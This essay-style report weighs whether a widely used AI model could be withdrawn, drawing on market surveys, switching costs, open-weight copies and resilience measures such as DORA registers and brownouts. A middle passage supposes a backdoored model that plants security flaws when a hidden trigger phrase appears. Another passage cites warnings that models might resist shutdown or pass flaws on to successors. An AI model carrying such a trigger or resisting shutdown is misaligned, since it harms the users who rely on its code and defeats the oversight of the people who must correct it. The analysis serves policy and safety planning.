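Surveys suggest that three companies supply most of the AI models businesses use, but differ on which one leads. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of executives at 100 very large companies, where OpenAI received about 56% of spending on models. Wang, Kahl and Xu work for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that owns a stake in OpenAI. SaaStr (2026) reports a survey of about 500 respondents in which OpenAI led Anthropic by only 8 percentage points, down from 41 a year earlier. Langfuse (2025), which sells software for monitoring AI applications, found that OpenAI's share fell from 82.7% to 55.3% in eleven months. The website aigazine puts Anthropic first in its figures for 2025.

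| Source | What it measures | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | Large companies using it in real work | 78% | 44% | – |
| SaaStr, March 2026 | Companies using it and planning to continue | 56% | 48% | 40% |
| Langfuse, September 2025 | Share of the market | 55.3% | 7.3% | 13.1% |
| aigazine, 2025 | Share of business usage | 27% | 40% | 21% |

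Each of these shares covers all of a provider's models, but a provider would normally withdraw only one. Wang and colleagues found that 46% of OpenAI's customers, or roughly 36% of all the companies surveyed, used GPT-5.2 or its Pro version in real work. That is a large share for one model, but well short of the whole economy, and the sample was not random.

In the same survey, 81% of companies were using or testing at least three families of models, up from 68% less than a year earlier. But companies often choose different models for different jobs, so this variety may not make any one model much easier to withdraw. A company might write software with Claude and answer customers with ChatGPT without having tested either as a substitute for the other.

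The software company Zapier asked 500 US executives what would happen if their main AI vendor shut off its service the next day, and 47% said their companies would stop functioning properly, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). Few of the executives can have experienced such a shutdown, so their answers are guesses. The question was also about losing a whole vendor, which is worse than losing one model. Many businesses evidently depend on a few providers, but it is less clear that much of the economy depends on any single model.

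### Faults that a provider can repair

Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to expect that some serious faults will be discovered late, but this matters much less if the provider can repair the model without withdrawing it.

A filter can deal with a fault if the dangerous requests or answers are recognisable. Further training can change a habit such as flattering users, but it takes longer and may change other behaviour too. Panin (2026), in *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don't Control*, cites a 2024 study by Ma, Yang and Kästner, which found that when providers updated their models, accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of instructions and model tested, and by more than 5 percentage points in about 41%. The study is old by the standards of AI, but it suggests that an update that repairs one fault can make a model noticeably less accurate elsewhere, causing some of the same trouble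 as a withdrawal.

Removing the model might be the only way to fix some faults. Suppose somebody tampered with a model's training so that the model leaves a security hole in any program it writes when the request contains a certain phrase. The provider learns of the tampering but not the phrase. It can't filter for a phrase it doesn't know, and each security hole looks like an ordinary programming mistake. The provider could retrain the model, but tests that didn't include the phrase would pass whether or not the retraining had worked. Removal might also be the only remedy if a court ruled that the provider had no right to use its training data.

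A fault like this could outlast the model that first had it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, warned that if models come to build their own successors, they could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". Customers who moved to the next version would then still have the fault.

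The second premise is possible, but no known case involves an unfixable fault in a widely used model. Anthropic could largely block the Fable 5 jailbreak with a classifier, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra was unreliable before releasing it.

### Whether dependents could switch in time

Rival models are the main reason to think that most customers could cope with the withdrawal of a dominant model. TechRadar's *Why every enterprise needs an AI model exit strategy*, written by the founder of a company that supplies AI to health care firms, claims that a feature unique to one provider is often available from several others within weeks. Open-weight models are about four months behind the best hosted ones on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. A customer that lost the best model could therefore usually find another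 almost as capable.

Frequent retirements also give customers practice in switching. TechCentral.ie reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. But customers could have put new work on new models and left much of their older work where it was. Anthropic's sales grew by 145% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, so growth made up about 59% of the second quarter's revenue. Wang and colleagues found that many OpenAI customers keep using earlier models because they still "work well enough".

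Preparation also affects how disruptive a withdrawal is. Jan Karstens, the technology chief of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that teams that had planned for any model to disappear overnight "barely noticed" when Anthropic disabled Fable 5. He said everyone else had to scramble, even though the model was only three days old.

PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that customers can leave so easily. According to the note, companies have built Claude Code so deeply into the automated steps that test and release their software, and into their regulatory compliance procedures, that swapping the model would not dislodge it. It argues that a lead in capability lasts six to twelve months but that switching costs last longer. The note is about why customers stay with Anthropic voluntarily, so it offers little evidence of how fast they could leave if they had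 to.

*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes "software production lock-in", in which an organisation can become tied to the model it uses to write software, as well as to the software itself and the machines that run it. If a provider withdrew such a model, its customers would have to rebuild some of their tools without the model that had helped build them.

Rivals would also need enough computers to take on the extra work. If a model that handled 40% of all requests disappeared, the others would have to handle two-thirds more than before. Capacity can run short even when no model has been withdrawn, as it did when OpenAI closed its $200 plan to new subscribers. The provider of the withdrawn model could ease the shortage by running an older model on the same machines. Rivals can also fail at the same time. The Business Index's *Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every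 AI Company at Once* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on the same day because they relied on shared cloud infrastructure.

Switching to a rival model does not help if every current model has the same fault, perhaps because their developers used similar training methods. Those who depend on the withdrawn model would have to go back to ordinary software or to people. Withdrawing one model would also remove only part of the danger, so a government would have to decide whether to stop all of them.

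Most businesses could probably switch within weeks or months, at some cost. The third premise is most plausible for uses where a short interruption or a wrong answer can injure people. A hospital has to test a replacement before trusting it with prescriptions, and can't stop prescribing in the meantime. Nobody seems to have published a count of the hospitals or payment systems that would fail without a particular model, so it is hard to tell how common such cases are.

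### Whether the provider would leave it running

A provider has strong financial reasons to keep selling a popular model. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing and must pay much of this however little its customers use. Many customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, and some might not come back after a withdrawal. But they could leave just as quickly if they learned that Anthropic was knowingly selling a dangerous model.

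Anthropic could afford to withdraw a dominant model for a short time. Suppose one model earned half of the $16.8 billion in revenue that the company reported for the third quarter of 2026. Removing it would cost about $91 million a day, or about $1.3 billion over two weeks, if no customer moved to another Claude model. That is about 1% of the $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of June, according to figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Losing those customers permanently would be much more serious.

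Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow its development of new models unless the rest of the industry does too. The fear of losing ground to rivals would also affect a decision to withdraw a faulty model. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This duty gives its directors a reason to withdraw a dangerous model even if it is profitable, but doesn't specify how much profit to give up.

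The risk of lawsuits probably favours withdrawal. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that people could sue it over harm its models cause. A provider that kept selling a model after learning of a serious fault would be in a weaker legal position than one that hadn't known. But contracts may reduce this pressure. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* notes that providers can impose terms that disclaim responsibility and leave customers with the legal risk.

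Public pressure could favour keeping a model or withdrawing it. When OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users' protests brought it back within days. If a model had caused deaths, many people would demand its removal, while a hospital that relied on it might quietly ask for more time. A government facing both demands can order a withdrawal over the provider's objections. Anthropic has warned investors that restrictions like those on Fable 5 could happen again, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But governments are also customers, and the Pentagon kept using Claude during a war after labelling Anthropic a security risk.

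Providers can also restrict a model without stopping it. The fourth premise is therefore more believable if it means a provider would leave a faulty model running with restrictions for some months than if it means the provider would never withdraw it.

### Which kind of "cannot"

People may say a model "cannot be withdrawn" because of a technical obstacle, a legal obstacle, unacceptable harm or a refusal to pay. The four-premise argument is about unacceptable harm. In practice, a refusal to pay may be more common, because a customer may have decided not to test a substitute even though the test would have cost little.

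Contracts could conceivably create a legal obstacle to withdrawing a model. Herrera and Kahn report that Anthropic is trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts that they can't cancel. Such contracts could oblige a provider to keep a service available unless it had reserved the right to restrict a dangerous model. A court or regulator could release the provider from this obligation, so this obstacle is easier to remove than the others.

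Withdrawing a hosted model is rarely technically impossible, because the provider or its cloud partners control the machines. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that models could "resist shutdown", but no such resistance prevented the removal of Fable 5 or GPT-4o. Copies on closed government networks are an exception, because the provider may have no access to them.

An open-weight model cannot be completely withdrawn. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without contacting its developer, and the developer doesn't know who has copies, since people pass them on and store them offline. Adobe could build a shut-off date into Flash Player because users needed Adobe's program to play Flash files. A developer could put a similar check in the program it supplies with a model, but the weights are only numbers, and users can load them with another program that lacks the check.

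Open-weight models are also hard to withdraw because people copy and modify them. If 100,000 people have a model and 99% of them delete it, 1,000 people still have it, and any of them can put it back online the same day. People also retrain these models, compress them to run on smaller machines, and publish the results under new names. An inspector who searched for the original file would miss these versions, which might still have the original fault.

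How much this matters depends on who would want to keep the model. If it gives wrong answers about medicines, most users will delete it once they hear of the problem, so a public warning may work nearly as well as a recall. A warning would work less well for a model that helps people write computer viruses, because the people the developer most wants to stop are also the most likely to ignore the warning.

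Even an incomplete withdrawal can be useful. A government could order hosting companies to remove an open-weight model from their servers, which would probably stop much of its commercial use, though private copies would remain.

In September 2026, open-weight models handled more than a third of the text that companies processed with AI, up from 23% a year earlier, according to a survey of 200 companies cited in Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026). The respondents expected the share to reach 41% within a year. Panin recommends that companies run such models on their own hardware so that no provider can change them without the company's consent. This also prevents anyone else from repairing or recalling a dangerous copy.

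If thousands of hospitals ran their own copies of a faulty model, its developer couldn't switch those copies off. Each hospital, rather than the developer, would have to choose between its own safety and everyone else's.

### The same fault at three ages

A thought experiment with invented numbers shows how the decision to withdraw a hosted model changes as the model becomes embedded. The model copies figures from documents into other systems, and in one document out of 100,000 it replaces a figure with a different but plausible one. Nobody can predict which documents will be affected, filters miss the errors, and retraining has not fixed the fault. The provider could discover this when the model is three days, one year or five years old. By the fifth year, hospitals use the model for prescriptions and banks use it for payments.

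| | Three days | One year | Five years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Documents a day | 1 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Wrong figures a day | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost of the errors each month | 0.5 million | 50 million | 500 million |
| Cost of stopping at once | 0.1 million | 1 billion | 20 billion |
| Months of errors that cost as much as stopping | 0.2 | 20 | 40 |

Wider use makes the model's fault more harmful and the model harder to withdraw. The case for delay gets stronger only because customers dismiss the staff who used to do the work and build more systems on top of the model, so the harm from withdrawing it grows faster than the harm from its errors.

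If a provider withdraws a model three days after release, it should stop the model at once. Customers can return to the model they used the week before, much as they could when Anthropic disabled Fable 5.

After a year, an immediate stop would cost 1 billion, but giving customers time to prepare could lower that cost. Suppose the provider announces the fault, and each month customers move enough work to other models to cut the remaining cost of stopping by 20%. The errors cost 50 million a month, so waiting is worthwhile as long as the monthly reduction is larger than that, which is true for seven months. By then the errors have cost 350 million and stopping costs another 210 million, for a total of 560 million. If customers don't believe the announcement and nobody moves, waiting saves nothing, and after 20 months the errors alone have cost as much as stopping on the first day.

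After five years, hospitals and banks need 18 months to install and certify a replacement. Keeping the model running for those 18 months costs 9 billion in errors, while stopping at once costs 20 billion. The provider could reasonably decide to leave it running, as the four-premise argument predicts, and might reduce the damage by having people or ordinary software check every dose and payment. But the decision is reasonable only if the hospitals and banks build the replacement. If they take longer than 40 months, stopping at once would have been cheaper. The totals also don't show who is harmed, and patients who receive the wrong dose may gain nothing from the delay.

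A hosted model is unlikely to last five years on current schedules, which give GPT-5 only 16 months in OpenAI's API. An open-weight model could last that long more easily, for instance inside a medical device that a regulator approved with one version of the model. A hospital using the device would then need the manufacturer's help to replace the model, as with the scanners that ran Windows XP.

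## Measures that keep withdrawal possible

In the thought experiment, immediately shutting down a five-year-old model costs 20 billion, mainly because hospitals and banks need 18 months to install a replacement. Operators, providers and governments can lower that cost, but they have to start before anyone finds a fault.

### Registers of who depends on a system

A dependency register lists the outside systems an organisation uses and the work each one supports. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep one. Under Article 28, each firm must record all its contracts for computing services, mark those that support critical or important functions, and show the register to its supervisor on request.

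Regulators have already used the registers to identify the suppliers that European finance could least do without. *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, explains that the agency and two sister bodies collected the registers and named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. None is purely an AI company, but Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* quotes an official at Ireland's central bank who expects one to join the list "sooner rather than later".

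Regulators can therefore use the registers to see which suppliers many firms share, which no single bank can see. No one has tested whether this would make a withdrawal any faster. The registers also record contracts, so they can miss dependencies that don't have one. An insurer would list the firm that sells it a claims tool, but perhaps not the model inside the tool. Under DORA, firms have to consider subcontractors for critical work, which should reveal some of these models, though not one that an employee pays for with a personal account. The main burden is the staff time needed to keep the register up to date, since a developer can add a new model in an afternoon.

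### Planned short outages

A provider can also find unrecorded dependents through a brownout, which means switching a system off for a few hours some weeks before permanently removing it. GitHub used two brownouts when it dropped support for Subversion, an older system for tracking changes to code. According to GitHub's *Subversion brownouts* (2023), the first lasted eight hours on 13 November 2023, the second lasted 24 hours from 5 December, and permanent removal followed on 8 January 2024. This gave anyone whose work failed in the first outage eight weeks to fix it.

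The length of an outage matters because the outage reveals only the programs that try to use the system while it is off. If the outage starts at a random time, the chance that a program's next scheduled run falls within it is roughly as follows.

| How often the program runs | 1-hour outage | 8-hour outage | 24-hour outage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every hour | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Once a day | 4% | 33% | 100% |
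| Once a week | 0.6% | 5% | 14% |
| Once a month | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

A company that calculates its payroll once a month would probably notice nothing until the final date.

Planned outages can also alert customers who don't know they use the old system. GitHub (2025) warned that some customers might be using its old cache service, which stores files for reuse, through another company's product. It ran planned outages of four and eight hours in the two weeks before it shut the service down on 15 April.

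Short planned outages don't get every customer to move off a system before it is retired. Keap, a software company, was due to retire an old type of access key on 31 October 2024. On 5 August it began one-hour outages, at different times of day to reach customers in different parts of the world, and it later made them longer (*Legacy keys brown out schedule*). So many applications were still using the old keys in October that Keap added outages of 24 and 48 hours (*Legacy API Key Brownout Schedule Additions*, 2024). The short outages may have missed these applications, or their owners may have seen an error disappear by itself and done nothing.

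This method interrupts dependents' work. GitHub (2018) cancelled a week-long outage of another old feature as too disruptive and replaced it with a series of outages that gradually increased. CircleCI, which rents out machines for testing software, scheduled three 24-hour outages before removing some of those machines in February 2026 (*Deprecation of Mac M1 and M2 resource classes*). Customers could opt out of the outages but not of the final removal date (*Managing resource class brownouts*). An opt-out weakens the test less than it might seem to, because a customer who uses it has evidently read the notice.

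Before withdrawing an old AI model, its provider could refuse requests to it for an hour, then for a day. That would alert a small business whose website plug-in still used the model. An ambulance service that relied on it would need an exemption, or a test arranged in advance with extra staff on duty.

### The encryption reversal of March 2020

Even after finding the dependents, a provider may not accept the harm of cutting them off. Browsers and websites use a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS) to encrypt the data they exchange. The makers of the main browsers agreed to disable its two oldest versions, 1.0 and 1.1, which had known weaknesses. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, announced its plan in October 2018, according to Mozilla's *It's the Boot for TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (2020). It tried the change in test versions of Firefox from late 2019, and its engineers expected the final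 step to affect thousands of sites.

Mozilla disabled the old versions for ordinary users on 10 March 2020. Anyone who visited a site that had not upgraded saw an error page with a button that turned the old versions back on. Nine days later Mozilla turned them back on for everyone, explaining in its release notes that this was to allow access to "critical government sites sharing COVID19 information". Sophos' *Firefox 78 is out with a mysteriously empty list of security fixes* identifies these as US government sites.

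*Remote pref override to re-enable TLS 1.0*, the Mozilla engineers' own record, also mentions competitors. Tsai's *Chrome and Firefox Postpone Disabling TLS 1.0 and 1.1* reports that Google had paused new releases of its Chrome browser because of changed work schedules. That left Firefox as the only major browser without the old encryption. A user who couldn't open a health page in Firefox could open it in Chrome and might well have blamed Firefox. When Google and Microsoft appeared to be postponing the change until June, Mozilla decided to wait too. It disabled the old TLS versions again on 30 June, 16 weeks after the first attempt, and kept the button.

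Mozilla had taken most of the precautions a careful provider could take. It had given 17 months' notice, tested the change, estimated how many sites would fail and let users override the block. Much the same sites probably needed the old encryption in March as in February, but the pandemic made losing some of them far more serious. A provider that knows how many dependents it has can still misjudge the harm of a withdrawal, because an old system may suddenly become vital.

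Still, the reversal delayed the withdrawal by only a few months. Mozilla could change the setting remotely in installed copies of Firefox, within hours if necessary, so a failed attempt did limited damage. But the reversal allowed weaker encryption on every site that still used it, for the sake of a few health pages. The button had the same fault, since one click turned the old versions on for all sites. An exception for the health sites alone would have been safer, if Mozilla could have built one in time. AI providers can make narrow exceptions more easily because they can usually tell which customer sent a request.

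### A fallback that works

A website can support old and new encryption at once, so the health sites could have had the newer version ready before March 2020. Similarly, an operator can keep a second AI model ready, which makes switching cheaper and, more importantly, faster.

The operator has to maintain instructions and tests for the second model and should regularly send it some real work. Suppose it would cost $700 a month to have the second model write all of the insurance claims tool's letters. Sending it 5% of them would add $35 a month to the bill, and a day of a developer's time each month might add $600. Together, these would nearly double a small firm's cost of using AI. A firm with a hundred times as many letters would pay about $4,100 on top of a bill of around $70,000, an increase of about 6%.

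The evidence that fallbacks work for AI is mostly anecdotal, such as the software executive's remark that prepared teams barely noticed the loss of Fable 5. The evidence that an untested backup can fail is better, since TSB's platform broke down after the bank had tested only one of its two data centres. On Amazon Bedrock, customers can also lose access to an older model if they leave it unused.

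The fallback may also have the same fault as the model it replaces. An older model from the same provider is usually the easiest substitute because the instructions need the fewest changes, but the provider probably trained both models in similar ways. Several other models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did, so if the government had banned every model with that ability, customers might have lost their fallback too.

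Suppose a model has a 5% chance each year of a fault serious enough for withdrawal. If the fallback is an older model from the same provider that shares 60% of such faults, the operator has a 3% chance each year of losing both. With a rival's model that shares 20%, the chance is 1%. Either risk may be acceptable for summarising letters, but for prescriptions a hospital needs a different kind of fallback, such as ordinary software or pharmacists who can do the checks themselves. Pharmacists need practice as much as a spare model needs testing, so the hospital might have them work without the model one day a month.

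### Exit plans required by law

An operator may understand the need for a fallback and still decline to pay for one, especially when other people would suffer most of the harm. DORA requires financial firms to prepare. If an outside service supports a critical or important function, the firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business or harming its customers. According to the article's text on EUR-Lex, the firm must identify alternatives and write an exit plan that it has "sufficiently tested". Testing should be proportionate to the firm's size and risks, but the article doesn't specify how much is enough.

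Compliance has been uneven. The European Central Bank (2026) found that some banks were behind on renegotiating supplier contracts and planning how to keep operating, and it announced inspections. Mondaq's *Not just a box ticking exercise* reports that Malta's financial regulator found that most of the firms it reviewed had no established resilience testing.

Financial firms reported 3,383 major computer incidents in 2025, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* (2026). About 29% began with a failure at a supplier. Two-thirds of all incidents caused little or no disruption, so firms evidently cope with many short failures. This is weak evidence that their exit plans would work, because a bank can wait out a cloud outage but not the permanent withdrawal of a model.

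DORA affects AI providers mainly through their customers. In July 2026 the EU's financial regulators issued a statement on how they expect firms to manage risks from the most advanced AI models. It puts no new legal duties on the providers, but Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026) advises them to expect closer scrutiny from the banks and insurers that buy from them.

DORA could hinder an emergency withdrawal because it requires contracts for critical services to include a transition period, during which the provider keeps the service running while the customer moves. This protects a bank from a provider that leaves suddenly for commercial reasons, but it could also oblige a provider to keep supplying a dangerous model. The law refers to functions and services, not to particular models, so the provider might be able to comply by supplying a different one, though a bank that had tested only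 the old model might object.

### Contract terms that allow withdrawal

Providers can reduce this legal risk by reserving the right to restrict or withdraw a model, as O'Brien and colleagues advise. Such a clause is easy to write, but it transfers risk to the customer, who may want a lower price or choose a rival that promises more. It also does not reduce the harm a withdrawal would cause, and a provider may still decide not to use the right, as OpenAI did with Cursor.

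A fairer contract might let the provider withdraw a model immediately for a serious safety fault if it offers a substitute, and require full notice otherwise. The provider would then be tempted to describe commercial decisions as safety decisions. Requiring it to state its reason in writing to the customer or a regulator would make this harder.

### Limits on relying on one model

Limiting how much critical work depends on one model reduces the number of dependents and the capacity that rivals need to replace it. For example, if no model handles more than a quarter of the hospital prescriptions that use AI, withdrawing one adds at most a third to the others' combined workload.

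Current law doesn't go that far. Before a financial firm signs a contract for a critical service, DORA requires it to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already relies on that supplier or a closely connected one. The firm may still sign if either is true. Like DORA, Britain's rules provide for direct oversight of critical suppliers, and they were applied to Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle from 13 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). Oversight may make these suppliers more reliable, but it does not limit how much anyone uses them.

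A cap would be expensive for operators because they would have to test and maintain two models, and perhaps use the worse one for part of their work. It would also be easy to get wrong. A bank that buys Claude from both Amazon and Microsoft has two suppliers but still depends on one model. If every bank divides its work between the same two models, each bank looks diversified, but the whole industry still depends on those two. Regulators would have to count models across the industry, including those inside other products, and would need much better registers to do it.

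### Abrupt and political withdrawal

Making withdrawal easier also makes it easier to withdraw a model for bad reasons. A government will hesitate to order a shutdown over a political quarrel if it would close hospitals, but has less reason to hesitate if every hospital can switch to a replacement within a day. If preparation cuts the cost of each withdrawal from 1 billion to 200 million but makes withdrawals more than five times as common, the total cost rises.

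This objection applies more strongly to some measures than to others. A fallback or exit plan protects a customer whatever the reason for the withdrawal, and it would have helped Pentagon staff who lost Claude in a dispute over its terms of use. Leaving hospitals unprepared to deter governments would put patients at risk whenever a model really was dangerous. Contract clauses and legal powers are more worrying because they make withdrawal easier for the provider or the government without reducing the customer's loss.

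Limits on the power to order a recall could help. The European Commission's step-by-step procedure makes an arbitrary recall less likely but could be too slow in an emergency, while the US order against Fable 5 was fast but poorly explained. A compromise would be an order that takes effect immediately and lapses after two weeks unless a court extends it. The court could examine the evidence in private, since publishing a jailbreak would help other people use it.
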